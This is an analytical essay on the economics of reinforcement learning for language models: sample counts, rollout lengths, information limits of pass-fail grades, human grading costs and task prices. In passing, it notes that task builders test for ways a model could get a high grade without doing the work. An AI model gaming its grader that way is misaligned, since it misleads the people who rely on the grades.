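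Lengthening rollouts could explain why the line is so shallow. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of samples, and the number of samples rises only with the square root of compute, then the line is half as steep as it would be with rollouts of constant length. OpenAI has not published the rollout lengths needed to test this for o1. But Ord argues that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. In his comparison of two Claude models, the reasoning model could use about 30 times as many tokens productively. So developers have a reason to make each sample longer, even though the shallow line seems to call for more samples.

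In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI advises caution about the 10,000-fold figure. The figure comes from slopes read from a few points on OpenAI's charts, and Epoch AI objects that the compute axis had no numbers. Ord partly answers this objection with a later version of the o1 charts, on which OpenAI labelled the relative amounts of compute. Epoch AI's better argument is that the slope depends on the algorithm. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, the best method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as GRPO did, though at a much smaller scale than o1. With better algorithms, a developer needs fewer extra samples for the same gain.

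Cost limits how far reinforcement learning can grow. Ord estimates that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning. He calculates that this would use five years of the world's electricity for a company already at Grok 4's level. He expects developers to scale up reinforcement learning by perhaps another factor of 10 or 100 before further growth becomes expensive.

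Using more rollouts per prompt raises the number of samples more directly. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a small model with 1.5 billion parameters that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt, and continued training it with 512. They argue mathematically that an update based on few rollouts can reduce the probability of correct outputs that the model didn't sample, and that using more rollouts reduces this effect. After 123 hours, the model's mathematics score had risen from 61.7 to 62.9. A comparison run that stayed at 16 rollouts per prompt scored 62.0 after 134 hours.

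The full run with the larger groups generated 20.0 million samples in 191 steps, nearly four times R1-Zero's count, in about a ninth of the GPU-hours. The software discarded the groups with uniform grades, which left 12.5 million samples for the updates (191 steps × 128 prompts × 512 rollouts). Each generated sample took about two seconds of one GPU's time, against 68 for R1-Zero, mostly because the model was much smaller. Generating many answers to the same prompt at once also uses the hardware better, and the GPUs produced answers about twice as fast with groups of 512 as with groups of 16.

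The larger groups used many more grades but, with equal compute, improved the success rate by only a third of a percentage point across more than 10,000 test problems. Liu and colleagues tried no group sizes between 16 and 512, so a group of 64 might have done nearly as well.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, tested many more group sizes, from 8 to 2,048, in experiments that used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three small models. They measured each budget in rollouts (prompts per step × group size × steps) and looked for the best way to divide it among the three factors. The best group size rose with the budget and then levelled off. With problems the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, it levelled off at 512, and groups of 2,048 brought no further gain. With problems the model almost never solved, it levelled off earlier, because large groups spent many rollouts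 on problems that still gave the model nothing to learn from. The limit also depends on the number of problems. With 500 problems instead of 6,000, the best size stopped rising at 256, and larger groups led to overfitting, in which the model gets better on its training problems and worse on new ones.

These experiments show how to divide a given number of rollouts. They do not show that developers with more compute will generate more rollouts, because the total was fixed in advance for each comparison. A developer who moved from groups of 16 to groups of 512 and took 1/32 as many steps would need the same number of grades. But the best number of steps also rose with the budget, so a developer with a growing budget would have reason to increase both the group size and the number of steps.

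### Longer rollouts and the one-bit limit

Agent tasks have the opposite effect on the count. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord notes that the first version of R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem and the May 2025 version about 23,000. For much longer tasks, he cites tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. METR let o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, including the text it read, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that o3 wrote about a million tokens per task.

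If developers train on tasks like these, as he expects, a budget that covers 5.3 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens would cover only 53,000 rollouts of a million tokens. But METR's figures come from testing a finished model. They indicate how long rollouts would need to be in training on such tasks, but not how much of any developer's training consists of such tasks.

Long rollouts also slow training, and adding chips can't easily shorten them. Patel and Kourabi point out that computer-use tasks often last several hours and slow down each round of training. R1-Zero's run had 650 rounds of generation. If each round took three hours, they would take 81 days in total unless the developer let them overlap.

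Rollouts can also get shorter, because newer models often need fewer tokens for the same work. Epoch AI's reply to Ord gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on it. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. A developer who kept the tasks the same could therefore run more rollouts with the same compute, but developers may use the saving to move to longer tasks instead.

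Ord's essay is mainly about how little a model learns from the grade on a long rollout. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail grade can carry at most one bit, whether the rollout has a hundred tokens or a million. It carries the full bit only if the model succeeds half the time, since an expected result says less. With a success rate of p, the average information is

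$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This gives 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits when it is 10%, and 0.08 bits when it is 1%.

In pre-training, by contrast, the model learns from every token, because its prediction can be compared with the actual next token. Ord estimates that each token provides at most 16 bits of information at the start and around 3 bits for most of pre-training. A pass-or-fail grade provides at most 0.0001 bits per token for a 10,000-token rollout, and at most 0.000001 bits per token for a million-token rollout. On this measure, the number of grades limits how much a run can teach the model, however much compute the developer spends. If R1-Zero's 5.3 million samples had received only pass-or-fail grades, those grades would have contained at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte.

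Ord notes that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn less than the limit in either kind of training. A grader could also provide more information by giving partial credit. A score out of ten could carry up to 3.3 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from even a very fine scale. Bits also differ in value, since it is nearly always useful to know whether the model completed its task but seldom useful to know the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. Reinforcement learning has clearly produced large gains in mathematics and coding despite the small amount of information it provides. Ord's best guess is that the limit makes these gains narrow, so that models improve a great deal on the tasks they train on and less on everything else.

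If he is right, developers who want broad improvement will need grades on many different kinds of task, and longer rollouts would not reduce the number of grades they need.

### A study in which samples and compute grew together

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, studied how a model improves as a single training run continues. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The main experiments trained a model with eight billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems, with 48 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. They limited each rollout to about 14,000 tokens and used extra compute for more passes over the same problems. Under these conditions, the number of samples grows roughly in line with compute.

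The model was tested every 100 steps on 1,000 other problems, with 16 attempts at each. These tests added 16,000 graded attempts to every 76,800 used for training, about a fifth more. A count based on training steps leaves out these extra attempts.

They found that the success rate follows an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0) \times \frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here C is the compute spent so far, R_C is the success rate at that point, and R_0 is the starting success rate. A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model has made three quarters of the gain at three times C_mid and 90% at nine times C_mid. The last part of the improvement would thus take many more samples than the first half.

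To test the curve's predictions, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and then continued the run to 100,000. The later results closely followed the prediction. The researchers repeated the test with Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, fitting the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours and extending it to 45,000. When they repeated a smaller run three times, the estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02.

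Some training choices can raise a run's ceiling, which extra samples can't do. In one experiment, calculating the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so a developer with a large enough budget does better with fewer, longer rollouts. Llama 4 Scout matched the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. It uses about twice as many parameters per token, so it may have needed only about a twelfth as many samples, if its rollouts were equally long and the hardware ran equally efficiently.

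Changing the group size between 8 and 32 while holding the total batch constant made almost no difference. This is compatible with the results in *IsoCompute Playbook*, which come mostly from much larger changes.

The curve may be less reliable outside mathematics. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested similar curves on other models and found that the curves' accuracy depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

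### How well the growth in samples is documented

Fairly good evidence suggests that leading developers increased their reinforcement learning compute at least tenfold in 2025, although most of that evidence consists of charts without absolute amounts. The evidence on how the number of samples changed is much weaker, because developers have not published the rollout lengths needed to calculate sample counts from those charts.

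Epoch AI equates hundreds of millions of dollars of training with around 10²⁶ operations. For a hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, that would be enough for roughly 17 billion rollouts of 10,000 tokens or 170 million rollouts of a million tokens. That much money would probably buy fewer rollouts of either length, because Epoch AI's conversion assumes that chips run as efficiently as they do in pre-training.

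Open research runs don't show a steady rise either. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, reported in January 2025, used 5.3 million samples, and the *BroRL* run generated 20 million later that year. The runs in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, published in October 2026, used 1.6 million (200 × 512 × 16). These models differ too much in size and purpose for the numbers to form a trend.

Even in the study by Khatri and colleagues, the batch size of the largest run is uncertain. The main text gives it as 2,048 prompts, but also describes the study's larger batches as 2.5 times the usual 768 rollouts. That fits 2,048 rollouts much better than 2,048 prompts with 16 rollouts each. For o1 and o3, outsiders know neither the batch size nor the rollout length, so the tenfold increase in compute could have brought ten times as many graded samples or no more than before.

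## What it costs to have people grade every sample

Two multiplications turn a count of graded samples into a wage bill:

$$\text{labour hours} = \text{graded samples} \times \text{grading time} \times \text{graders per sample}$$

$$\text{cost} = \text{labour hours} \times \text{hourly pay}$$

Grading time is the working time a person needs to grade one sample to the required accuracy. The table below applies the formula to the 5.3 million samples that DeepSeek's settings imply for R1-Zero, with one grader per sample. The grading times and rates of pay are illustrative. A person-year is 2,080 hours, or 40 hours a week for 52 weeks, with no holidays.

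| Grading time | Hourly pay | Labour hours | Person-years | Cost | Multiple of computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $50 | 444,000 | 213 | $22 million | 110 |
| 30 minutes | $100 | 2.7 million | 1,280 | $266 million | 1,300 |
| 5 hours | $100 | 26.6 million | 12,800 | $2.7 billion | 13,000 |

The last column compares each wage bill with the $202,000 that *DeepSeek-R1* gives for the run's computing. Nobody would have paid people to grade this run, since a program could check the answers, but the wage bills show what grading would cost for a run of this size on tasks that only people can grade.

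Five minutes is too short to read most of R1-Zero's later answers. By step 8,000 they averaged about 9,000 tokens, or roughly 6,750 words at three quarters of a word per token. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 27 minutes, and mathematics usually takes longer to read than ordinary prose. In five minutes a grader could check the final answer and skim the working. A developer who wants people to judge how the model reached its answer should therefore start from something like the 30-minute row.

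### How long people take and what they earn

Researchers have timed people on many kinds of grading and checking, though mostly for tests and datasets rather than training runs. The quickest work takes about a minute per item. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checking AI-generated suggestions took an average of 71 seconds for each of the first three items and 48 seconds for each later one. They spent no longer on wrong suggestions than on right ones, which may mean they often didn't investigate.

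*MRMR* (2025), a test of how well AI systems find relevant documents and images, reports that annotating a question took ten minutes and that a second person took four minutes to validate the result. The base pay was $7 an hour, roughly what teaching assistants earned at the annotators' universities. For *RAVEL* (2026), researchers hired 36 people with at least a bachelor's degree to score texts written by AI, and paid them $10 for each set of nine scores, or about $1.11 per score.

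Expert work takes much longer. Comparing two scientific reviews and recording where they contradict each other took 30 to 40 minutes in *When Reviews Disagree* (2026). In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), engineers with at least three years' experience took an average of 68 minutes per case to compare two plans for testing an AI agent and the code for each.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful measurements for pricing professional work. It collected tasks from 44 occupations and had experienced professionals compare AI work with human work without knowing which was which. Monitoring software showed that experts took an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a given task. The experts estimated that doing the task took a professional 404 minutes on average, so grading took about 27% as long. At the median US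 wage for each occupation, the grading time was worth $86, or about $47 an hour. The real price was probably higher, because the experts had 14 years' experience on average. Testing each model took nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, which at more than an hour per comparison comes to about a person-year of grading. R1-Zero's run had 2,700 times as many samples to grade.

Research tasks take the longest to grade. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate the results of 20 machine learning papers from scratch. Each paper's rubric has 416 pass-or-fail criteria on average. In early trials, experts needed "tens of hours" to grade one attempt, though the study's cost comparison assumes 12 hours at a hypothetical $100 an hour. That estimate may be too low, because 12 hours leaves less than two minutes per criterion for a rubric of average length.

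The next table shows what 5.3 million grades would take at each of these rates. The cost is blank where the study doesn't state an hourly pay rate.

| Source | Work | Time per grade | Labour hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bias in the Loop* | Checking an AI suggestion | 55 seconds | 81,000 | |
| *MRMR* | Validating an annotated question | 4 minutes | 355,000 | $2.5 million |
| *RAVEL* | Scoring a text | Not stated | | $5.9 million |
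| *When Reviews Disagree* | Comparing two reviews | 30–40 minutes | 2.7–3.5 million | |
| *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* | Comparing plans and code | 68 minutes | 6.0 million | |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Comparing professional work | 109 minutes | 9.7 million | $458 million |
| Starace and colleagues | Grading a research replication | 12 hours (assumed) | 64 million | $6.4 billion |

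At the lowest rate, grading every sample would cost $2.5 million, still 12 times R1-Zero's computing cost. The range of costs is so wide that a claim about the cost of human grading means little unless it specifies the task. For professional work, the example estimate of 30 minutes at $100 an hour looks too low, mainly because 30 minutes is too short.

A developer could save grading time by giving all the rollouts for a prompt to the same person. The 109 minutes include reading the request and its reference files, which a grader would only need to do once per group. If the reading takes an hour and each rollout takes another 20 minutes, one person would need 380 minutes to grade a group of 16, or about 24 minutes per sample. Sixteen separate graders would need 80 minutes each. But with a single grader, the developer would wait more than six hours for the group's grades.

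Graders may also spend less time on each sample when there are too many to grade. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out to double its output with AI. It analysed 196,212 code changes by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of the changes. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

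The study measures review time from a person's first review until the change is merged or closed, so it doesn't show how many minutes reviewers worked. It suggests that a developer who budgets for careful grading may pay for quick approvals instead. The share of changes that the company reversed did not rise, so the lighter reviewing did no obvious harm, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects.

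### What a second or third grader adds

Having a second person grade every sample doubles the labour. Whether that is worth paying for depends partly on how often graders disagree, and on simple questions they may hardly disagree. In *MARCH* (2025), five graduate-level annotators, paid $10 an hour, agreed on every item when they judged whether long answers were relevant, faithful and correct.

On harder judgements agreement is lower. Two people who judged AI agents' use of tools in *RideWay* (2026) agreed on 18 of 23 pairs, or 78%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

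$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa in *RideWay* is 0.66, which implies that the graders would have agreed on about 37% of the pairs by chance. The two graders of each text in *RAVEL* reached 0.71. But kappa can mislead when nearly every item gets the same label. On one question in *MARCH*, average agreement was 98.9%, yet a version of kappa for several graders was slightly below zero.

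The professionals in the study by Patwardhan and colleagues agreed with each other 71% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner. Graders who picked winners by tossing a coin would agree 50% of the time.

One can estimate from this how much extra graders would help. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that each grader finds it with probability q, and that their errors are independent. Two graders then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

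$$\text{agreement} = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Agreement of 71% corresponds to a q of about 82%. A majority vote of three such graders would be right about 92% of the time, a gain of ten percentage points, but would raise the cost per sample from $86 to $258.

A developer can get the same result for less by calling in the third grader only when the first two disagree. They disagree 29% of the time, so the average sample needs 2.29 graders and costs about $197.

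Real graders' errors are not fully independent. If they all favour long answers, a majority vote won't remove that bias. Some graders also disagree because they apply different standards. The human graders in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) had training in grading business-school cases, but each wrote a separate rubric, and on one case their scores ranged from 0% to 100%. A shared rubric would probably help more in that situation than having a third person grade.

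A majority vote is also the wrong rule when graders are looking for hidden faults. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found an overlap of only 3.4% between the criticisms made by two human reviewers of papers in *Nature* journals. The reviewers may still have agreed on whether a paper was good, but this suggests that a second reader finds problems the first one missed. Suppose each reader has a 50% chance of noticing that an agent did something harmful, and they work independently. If one report were enough, two readers would catch the harm 75% of the time and three would catch it 87.5% of the time, but three readers deciding by majority vote would catch it only 50% of the time.

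### Waiting for the grades

If 1,000 people split the 5.3 million samples and took five minutes per sample, each person would have 444 hours of work, or about 11 weeks at 40 hours a week. But R1-Zero's rollouts came in 650 rounds of 8,192, so in each round most people would grade eight samples and some would grade nine. Each round would therefore take 45 minutes, the time it takes to grade nine samples, and all 650 rounds would take 488 hours, or about 12 weeks.

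The computing took 198 hours. If the graders had to wait while the model wrote its answers and updated its weights, the run would take 686 working hours, or 17 weeks. At $50 an hour, the graders' idle time would cost $9.9 million, about 49 times the original computing bill. The GPUs would also sit idle during grading and outside working hours. Reserving all 512 for 17 weeks at $2 an hour each would cost nearly $3 million instead of $202,000.

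A developer could avoid much of this waste by having people grade one round while the model produces the next, although the model would then learn from slightly outdated attempts. The developer could also use the GPUs for other work while people grade. If each grade takes five minutes, time is therefore less of an obstacle than cost. A run of three or four months is slow but possible, but the developer would have to pay $22 million in wages however well it organised the work.

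The delay becomes a much bigger problem when each sample takes a long time to grade. At 30 minutes per sample, each of the 1,000 graders would have about 2,700 hours of work, or 1.3 years. At five hours per sample, that rises to 26,600 hours, or nearly 13 years.

If each sample took five hours to grade, grading would take 3,250 hours over the whole run, or 81 working weeks, even with 8,192 graders, one for every sample in a round. Grading around the clock would reduce this to 135 days, but the developer would need about four times as many people to cover the shifts.

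To go faster, several people would have to share the grading of each rollout, or the model would have to produce more rollouts per round. The rubrics of Starace and colleagues make sharing possible in principle, since they break the work into criteria that an expert could check in under 15 minutes each. But that estimate assumes the expert already knows the paper, so everyone who shares the grading would first have to read it. Larger rounds would let more people work in parallel, but unless the developer also takes larger steps, the last updates in each round would use rollouts from a much older version of the model.

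How much grading delays the run also depends on how long the rollouts take. Patwardhan and colleagues report that GPT-5 finished its tasks 90 times faster than people, which works out at about 4.5 minutes, so grading an attempt took roughly 24 times as long as producing it. The agents tested by Starace and colleagues could work for up to 12 hours. Spending 12 hours grading a 12-hour attempt would only double the total time, if the grading began at once and continued without a break.

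### Finding enough qualified people

The person-years in the first table are based on eight hours of grading a day, but *When Reviews Disagree* limited annotators to six hours to reduce fatigue. With that limit, the shortest grading time in the table would take 284 full-time people a year instead of 213. *MRMR* recommended at most ten questions a day, or about 100 minutes of annotation.

Training the graders would add little to the total labour. The engineers who took 68 minutes per case had completed a two-hour training session, with five practice cases and a round of calibration. Giving 1,000 graders two hours of training each would add 2,000 hours, less than half a percent of the labour in the cheapest illustration.

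Recruitment could be much harder. The professionals who wrote OpenAI's tasks needed at least four years' experience and went through an interview, a background check and a quiz. OpenAI selected fewer than 10% of applicants. It may have chosen its graders differently, but if a developer selected people at the same rate, it would need more than 12,800 applicants to fill the 1,280 full-time positions required when each grade takes 30 minutes. A large profession such as accounting or nursing could probably provide that many applicants at a high enough wage, but many research fields don't have that many qualified people.

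In a small field, finding graders can be harder than paying for them. One task Ye and Benton studied was writing a 1,000-word plan for the first experiment in an AI safety research project. They found that training directly on an expert's scores brought strong gains with up to about 100,000 samples, but they call this approach "not practically tractable". Their expert was an AI model standing in for a person. If people graded 100,000 plans at 30 minutes each and $100 an hour, the grading would cost $5 million, which a large developer could afford. But it would take 24 qualified researchers a full year of full-time grading, or 32 if each graded for at most six hours a day, leaving them little time for their own research.

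### When grading costs as much as computing

To judge whether grading or computing would dominate a run's cost, first divide the computing cost by the number of graded samples. Human grading costs the same as computing when

$$\text{grading time} = \frac{\text{computing cost per sample}}{\text{hourly pay} \times \text{graders per sample}}$$

If a competent person needs longer than this to grade a sample, grading will cost more than computing. R1-Zero's computing cost 3.8 cents per sample, so with one grader at $50 an hour, the break-even time is 0.038 / 50 hours, or 2.7 seconds. At the $7 an hour paid for *MRMR*, it is about 20 seconds. If each grade took five minutes, the break-even pay for R1-Zero's graders would be about 46 cents an hour.

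The cost of human grading is much closer to the cost of the rollout when rollouts are more expensive. For its professional tasks, OpenAI reports that GPT-5's work cost 474 times less than a professional's, which implies about 76 cents per attempt. Starace and colleagues estimate that a 12-hour attempt by o1 to replicate a paper costs $400. The table gives the break-even time for both, with R1-Zero for comparison.

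| Rollout | Computing cost | Break-even at $50 an hour | Break-even at $100 an hour | Likely grading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, reasoning problem | $0.038 | 2.7 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 5 minutes or more |
| GPT-5, professional task | $0.76 | 55 seconds | 27 seconds | 109 minutes |
| o1, research replication | $400 | 8 hours | 4 hours | 12 hours or more |

On the professional tasks, the $86 of grading cost about 113 times as much as the attempt. The research replications would take far longer to grade than the professional tasks, but 12 hours of grading at $100 an hour would cost only three times as much as the attempt. In both cases, the cost of the attempt is what OpenAI charged customers to run a finished model. A developer would pay less to generate a rollout itself but would also have to pay for the weight updates, so these two rows are only a rough guide to training costs.

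The test also works when a run's computing budget is known only roughly, but the result depends heavily on the number of samples. If a developer spends $100 million on computing for reinforcement learning and generates ten million samples, each sample costs $10 to compute. A grader paid $100 an hour could then spend six minutes on each sample before grading cost more than computing. With a billion samples, each would cost ten cents to compute, and the grader would have 3.6 seconds.

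A run that fails this test may still be affordable. At five minutes per grade and $50 an hour, grading R1-Zero's samples would cost 110 times as much as the computing, but a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training could afford the $22 million. At six minutes per grade and $100 an hour, grading ten million samples would cost only as much as the $100 million run itself, but the developer would still need that additional $100 million and a million hours of qualified labour, or about 480 people working full time for a year.

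## Paying people per task: answer keys, tests and rubrics

A developer can avoid most of this labour by paying people to write an answer key, test suite or rubric once per task. A program or an AI judge then applies it to every rollout.

OpenAI has offered customers a version of this for training its models on their own tasks. According to OpenAI's *Graders* documentation, the customer supplies a reference answer for each task and writes a grader with blanks for that answer and the model's output. The software fills in the blanks for every rollout and returns a grade between 0 and 1. The simplest graders check whether two strings match. Others run the customer's own code, for up to two minutes at a time, or use another model to compare the two texts. Customers can also combine graders. In one example, the grade is the average of a score for a name, which a small misspelling lowers only slightly,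 and a score for an email address, which has to match exactly. OpenAI is now phasing these graders out.

### The human cost per sample

The cost of writing a task spreads over all the rollouts that the model makes at it:

$$\text{human cost per graded sample} = \frac{\text{cost per task}}{\text{group size} \times \text{passes over the task}}$$

If a developer pays $1,000 for a task and runs two passes with 16 rollouts each, the task costs 1,000 / (16 × 2) = $31.25 per rollout. With 256 rollouts per pass, the same $1,000 comes to $1.95 per rollout.

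Whether this is cheaper than grading by hand depends on how long each grade takes. A 30-minute grade at $100 an hour costs $50, so a $1,000 task pays for itself after 20 rollouts. A five-minute grade at $50 an hour costs $4.17, so the same task needs 240 rollouts. This comparison somewhat overstates the cost of a written key, because the price of a task usually includes the prompt and any software the model works in, which a hand-graded run would need too.

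A run of R1-Zero's size, with 5.3 million samples, would need about 166,000 tasks at 16 rollouts per task and two passes. At $1,000 each, the tasks would cost $166 million. With 256 rollouts per task, the run would need 10,400 tasks, which would cost $10.4 million. The saving comes entirely from buying fewer tasks, but with too few tasks the model overfits, as it did in the *IsoCompute Playbook* experiments with 500 problems.

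Two passes is a realistic assumption for tasks of this kind. In *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a 2026 discussion among staff at Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks, Ege Erdil says each task is typically used "maybe a couple of times" per run. Erdil, who made the early estimate of R1's cost, argues that with more repetition the tasks lack the diversity a model needs to generalise. A developer can also reuse a task in later runs. Five runs with two passes each would reduce the $31.25 to $6.25.

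### What a task costs

Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, collected prices from 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build training tasks. Several agreed on a range of $200 to $2,000 per task. One founder said $20,000 was possible but rare, and such prices are mainly for very complex software engineering. The table applies the formula to these prices, with two passes throughout.

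| Cost per task | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 256 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $6.25 | $1.56 | $0.39 |
| $1,000 | $31.25 | $7.81 | $1.95 |
| $2,000 | $62.50 | $15.63 | $3.91 |
| $20,000 | $625 | $156 | $39 |

Some tasks also need an environment, the simulated setting in which the model acts. To train a model to use websites, developers buy working replicas for about $20,000 each, and a good replica of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. One replica may support hundreds of tasks. If it supports 200, it adds $100 to the cost of each task at the lower price and $1,500 at the higher.

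Part of a task's price pays for checking it. If the model never solves a task, the task may be impossible, and the builder may need a second expert to solve it without seeing the answer. Builders also test repeatedly for ways to get a high grade without doing the work. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. One interviewee thought a developer might drop a task once the success rate reached about 70%, which would limit the number of useful passes.

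Coding tasks can cost much less because programmers have already written the tests for their own purposes. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process, SWE-rebench, that starts with about 450,000 proposed code changes on the code-sharing site GitHub. It keeps a change only if at least one accompanying test fails before the change, every test that failed passes afterwards, and nothing that worked before stops working. An AI model writes the installation instructions. After this and other filters, 21,336 tasks remain. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Such collections probably need almost no new human labour per task, though Mechanize's staff doubt that tests gathered this way are good enough for training.

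### Whether human data costs more than computing

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that data labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing used to train leading models. They compared the combined estimated revenue of labelling companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor with the combined reported costs of the final training runs of models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

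These two totals cover different work. The revenue covers everything the labelling companies sold that year, including data for experiments and for models not on the list. The computing total covers only the final runs, and Zhu and Kang say in their footnotes that it leaves out earlier research and the cost of building data centres. If the other runs and experiments cost more than 2.1 times as much as the final runs, computing was the larger expense.

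The revenue figures are also uncertain. Zhu and Kang quote a press report of about $870 million for Scale AI in 2024, while Kourabi and Patel put it above $1.4 billion, which would raise the ratio. Much of the labelling was probably for other kinds of training. A product head at Scale AI said in February 2026 that reinforcement learning made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

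Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute most of the growth in labelling costs to Mercor, whose annualised revenue rose from $1 million to $100 million. A company of that size could hardly dominate a total that includes Scale AI, so the 88-fold figure looks like an average of the companies' growth factors, not the growth of the whole market.

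Their two case studies compare labelling with computing for a single model. The Chinese company MiniMax trained its M1 model with reinforcement learning on about 140,000 samples, which here means training problems and not graded rollouts. Zhu and Kang assume that a human-labelled problem costs $100:

$$140{,}000 \times \$100 = \$14\text{ million}$$

The computing cost about $0.5 million, so the labelling would have cost 28 times as much. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, 600 problems at $100 each would have cost $60,000, or 167 times the $360 computing cost.

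The $100 is an assumption in both cases, and MiniMax doesn't report what it paid for labelling. Zhu and Kang point out that labelling would cost more than computing even at $10 per problem. For MiniMax-M1, this is true at any price above $3.57 per problem. A developer that collects existing problems with known answers, as the *DAPO* researchers partly did, might pay less than that. Professional tasks cost more, and 140,000 tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would cost $28 million to $280 million.

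So the case studies fairly estimate what it would cost to commission the problems from people, but they don't show that anyone spent $14 million. The ratios are so high partly because these runs spent very little on computing, $3.57 per problem for MiniMax-M1 and 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL. A run that spent hundreds of dollars per problem on computing could easily reverse the result.

### Mechanize's argument for expensive tasks

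Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, expect computing of that order. They start from the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged customers for Grok 4's output, on the grounds that a developer gives up this income when it uses its chips for training. They put rollouts on advanced tasks at about 100,000 tokens and, from a trend of fivefold growth a year, expected 500,000 tokens a year later. A rollout of that length costs $7.50. With 64 rollouts per task, one run costs

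$$500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 = \$480$$

per task, and five uses of the task in research and production runs bring the computing to $2,400.

They then argue that good tasks and computing are complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. A developer that spends $2,400 on computing for a badly made $100 task wastes most of the $2,400. They therefore predicted in August 2025 that, within about a year, laboratories would prefer fewer, better tasks and pay a few thousand dollars for each.

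The three work at Mechanize and would profit if laboratories took this advice. Their post ends with an invitation to apply for jobs building such tasks. This is a reason to check their numbers. The post wrongly attributes the group size of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, whose disclosed settings give 16. With 16 rollouts, the computing cost falls to $120 per run, or $600 over five runs.

The inference from spending on computing to the price of a task is also weaker than it looks. If computing and tasks are complements, developers should pay more for tasks as computing per task rises, but that doesn't mean they should spend similar amounts on both. If a $300 task improves a model nearly as much as a $2,400 one, a developer does better to buy more of the $300 tasks. Erdil and colleagues give no measurements of how a model's improvement depends on the price of its tasks.

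In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, ryan_greenblatt (2025) made a similar argument but assumed much cheaper rollouts. He guessed that a long rollout on a hard software task costs $0.10 to $1 and that a developer might run 100 to 1,000 of them per task, for a total of $10 to $1,000. When a commenter pointed him to Mechanize's post, he agreed with its direction but thought it overstated spending on the average task by perhaps ten times or more.

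The commenter, jsd, noticed that the two sides disagreed about whether a rollout costs up to $1 or about $7.50, but hardly about the number of rollouts, since 64 in each of five runs make 320. ryan_greenblatt defended the lower figure, arguing that developers also train on many smaller tasks, that the model doesn't always write much reasoning, and that the price charged to customers could easily be three times the developer's computing cost. He granted that the gap narrows for the hardest software tasks. He also expected total spending on tasks to be about a tenth of spending on computing, because companies can buy more chips through an established process but can't quickly increase the supply of good tasks.

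The next table works out what each view implies for 320 rollouts. The $2.50 row is Mechanize's figure with a threefold markup removed.

| Cost per rollout | Computing per task | Task price if spending is equal | Task price at a tenth of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $32 | $32 | $3.20 |
| $1.00 | $320 | $320 | $32 |
| $2.50 | $800 | $800 | $80 |
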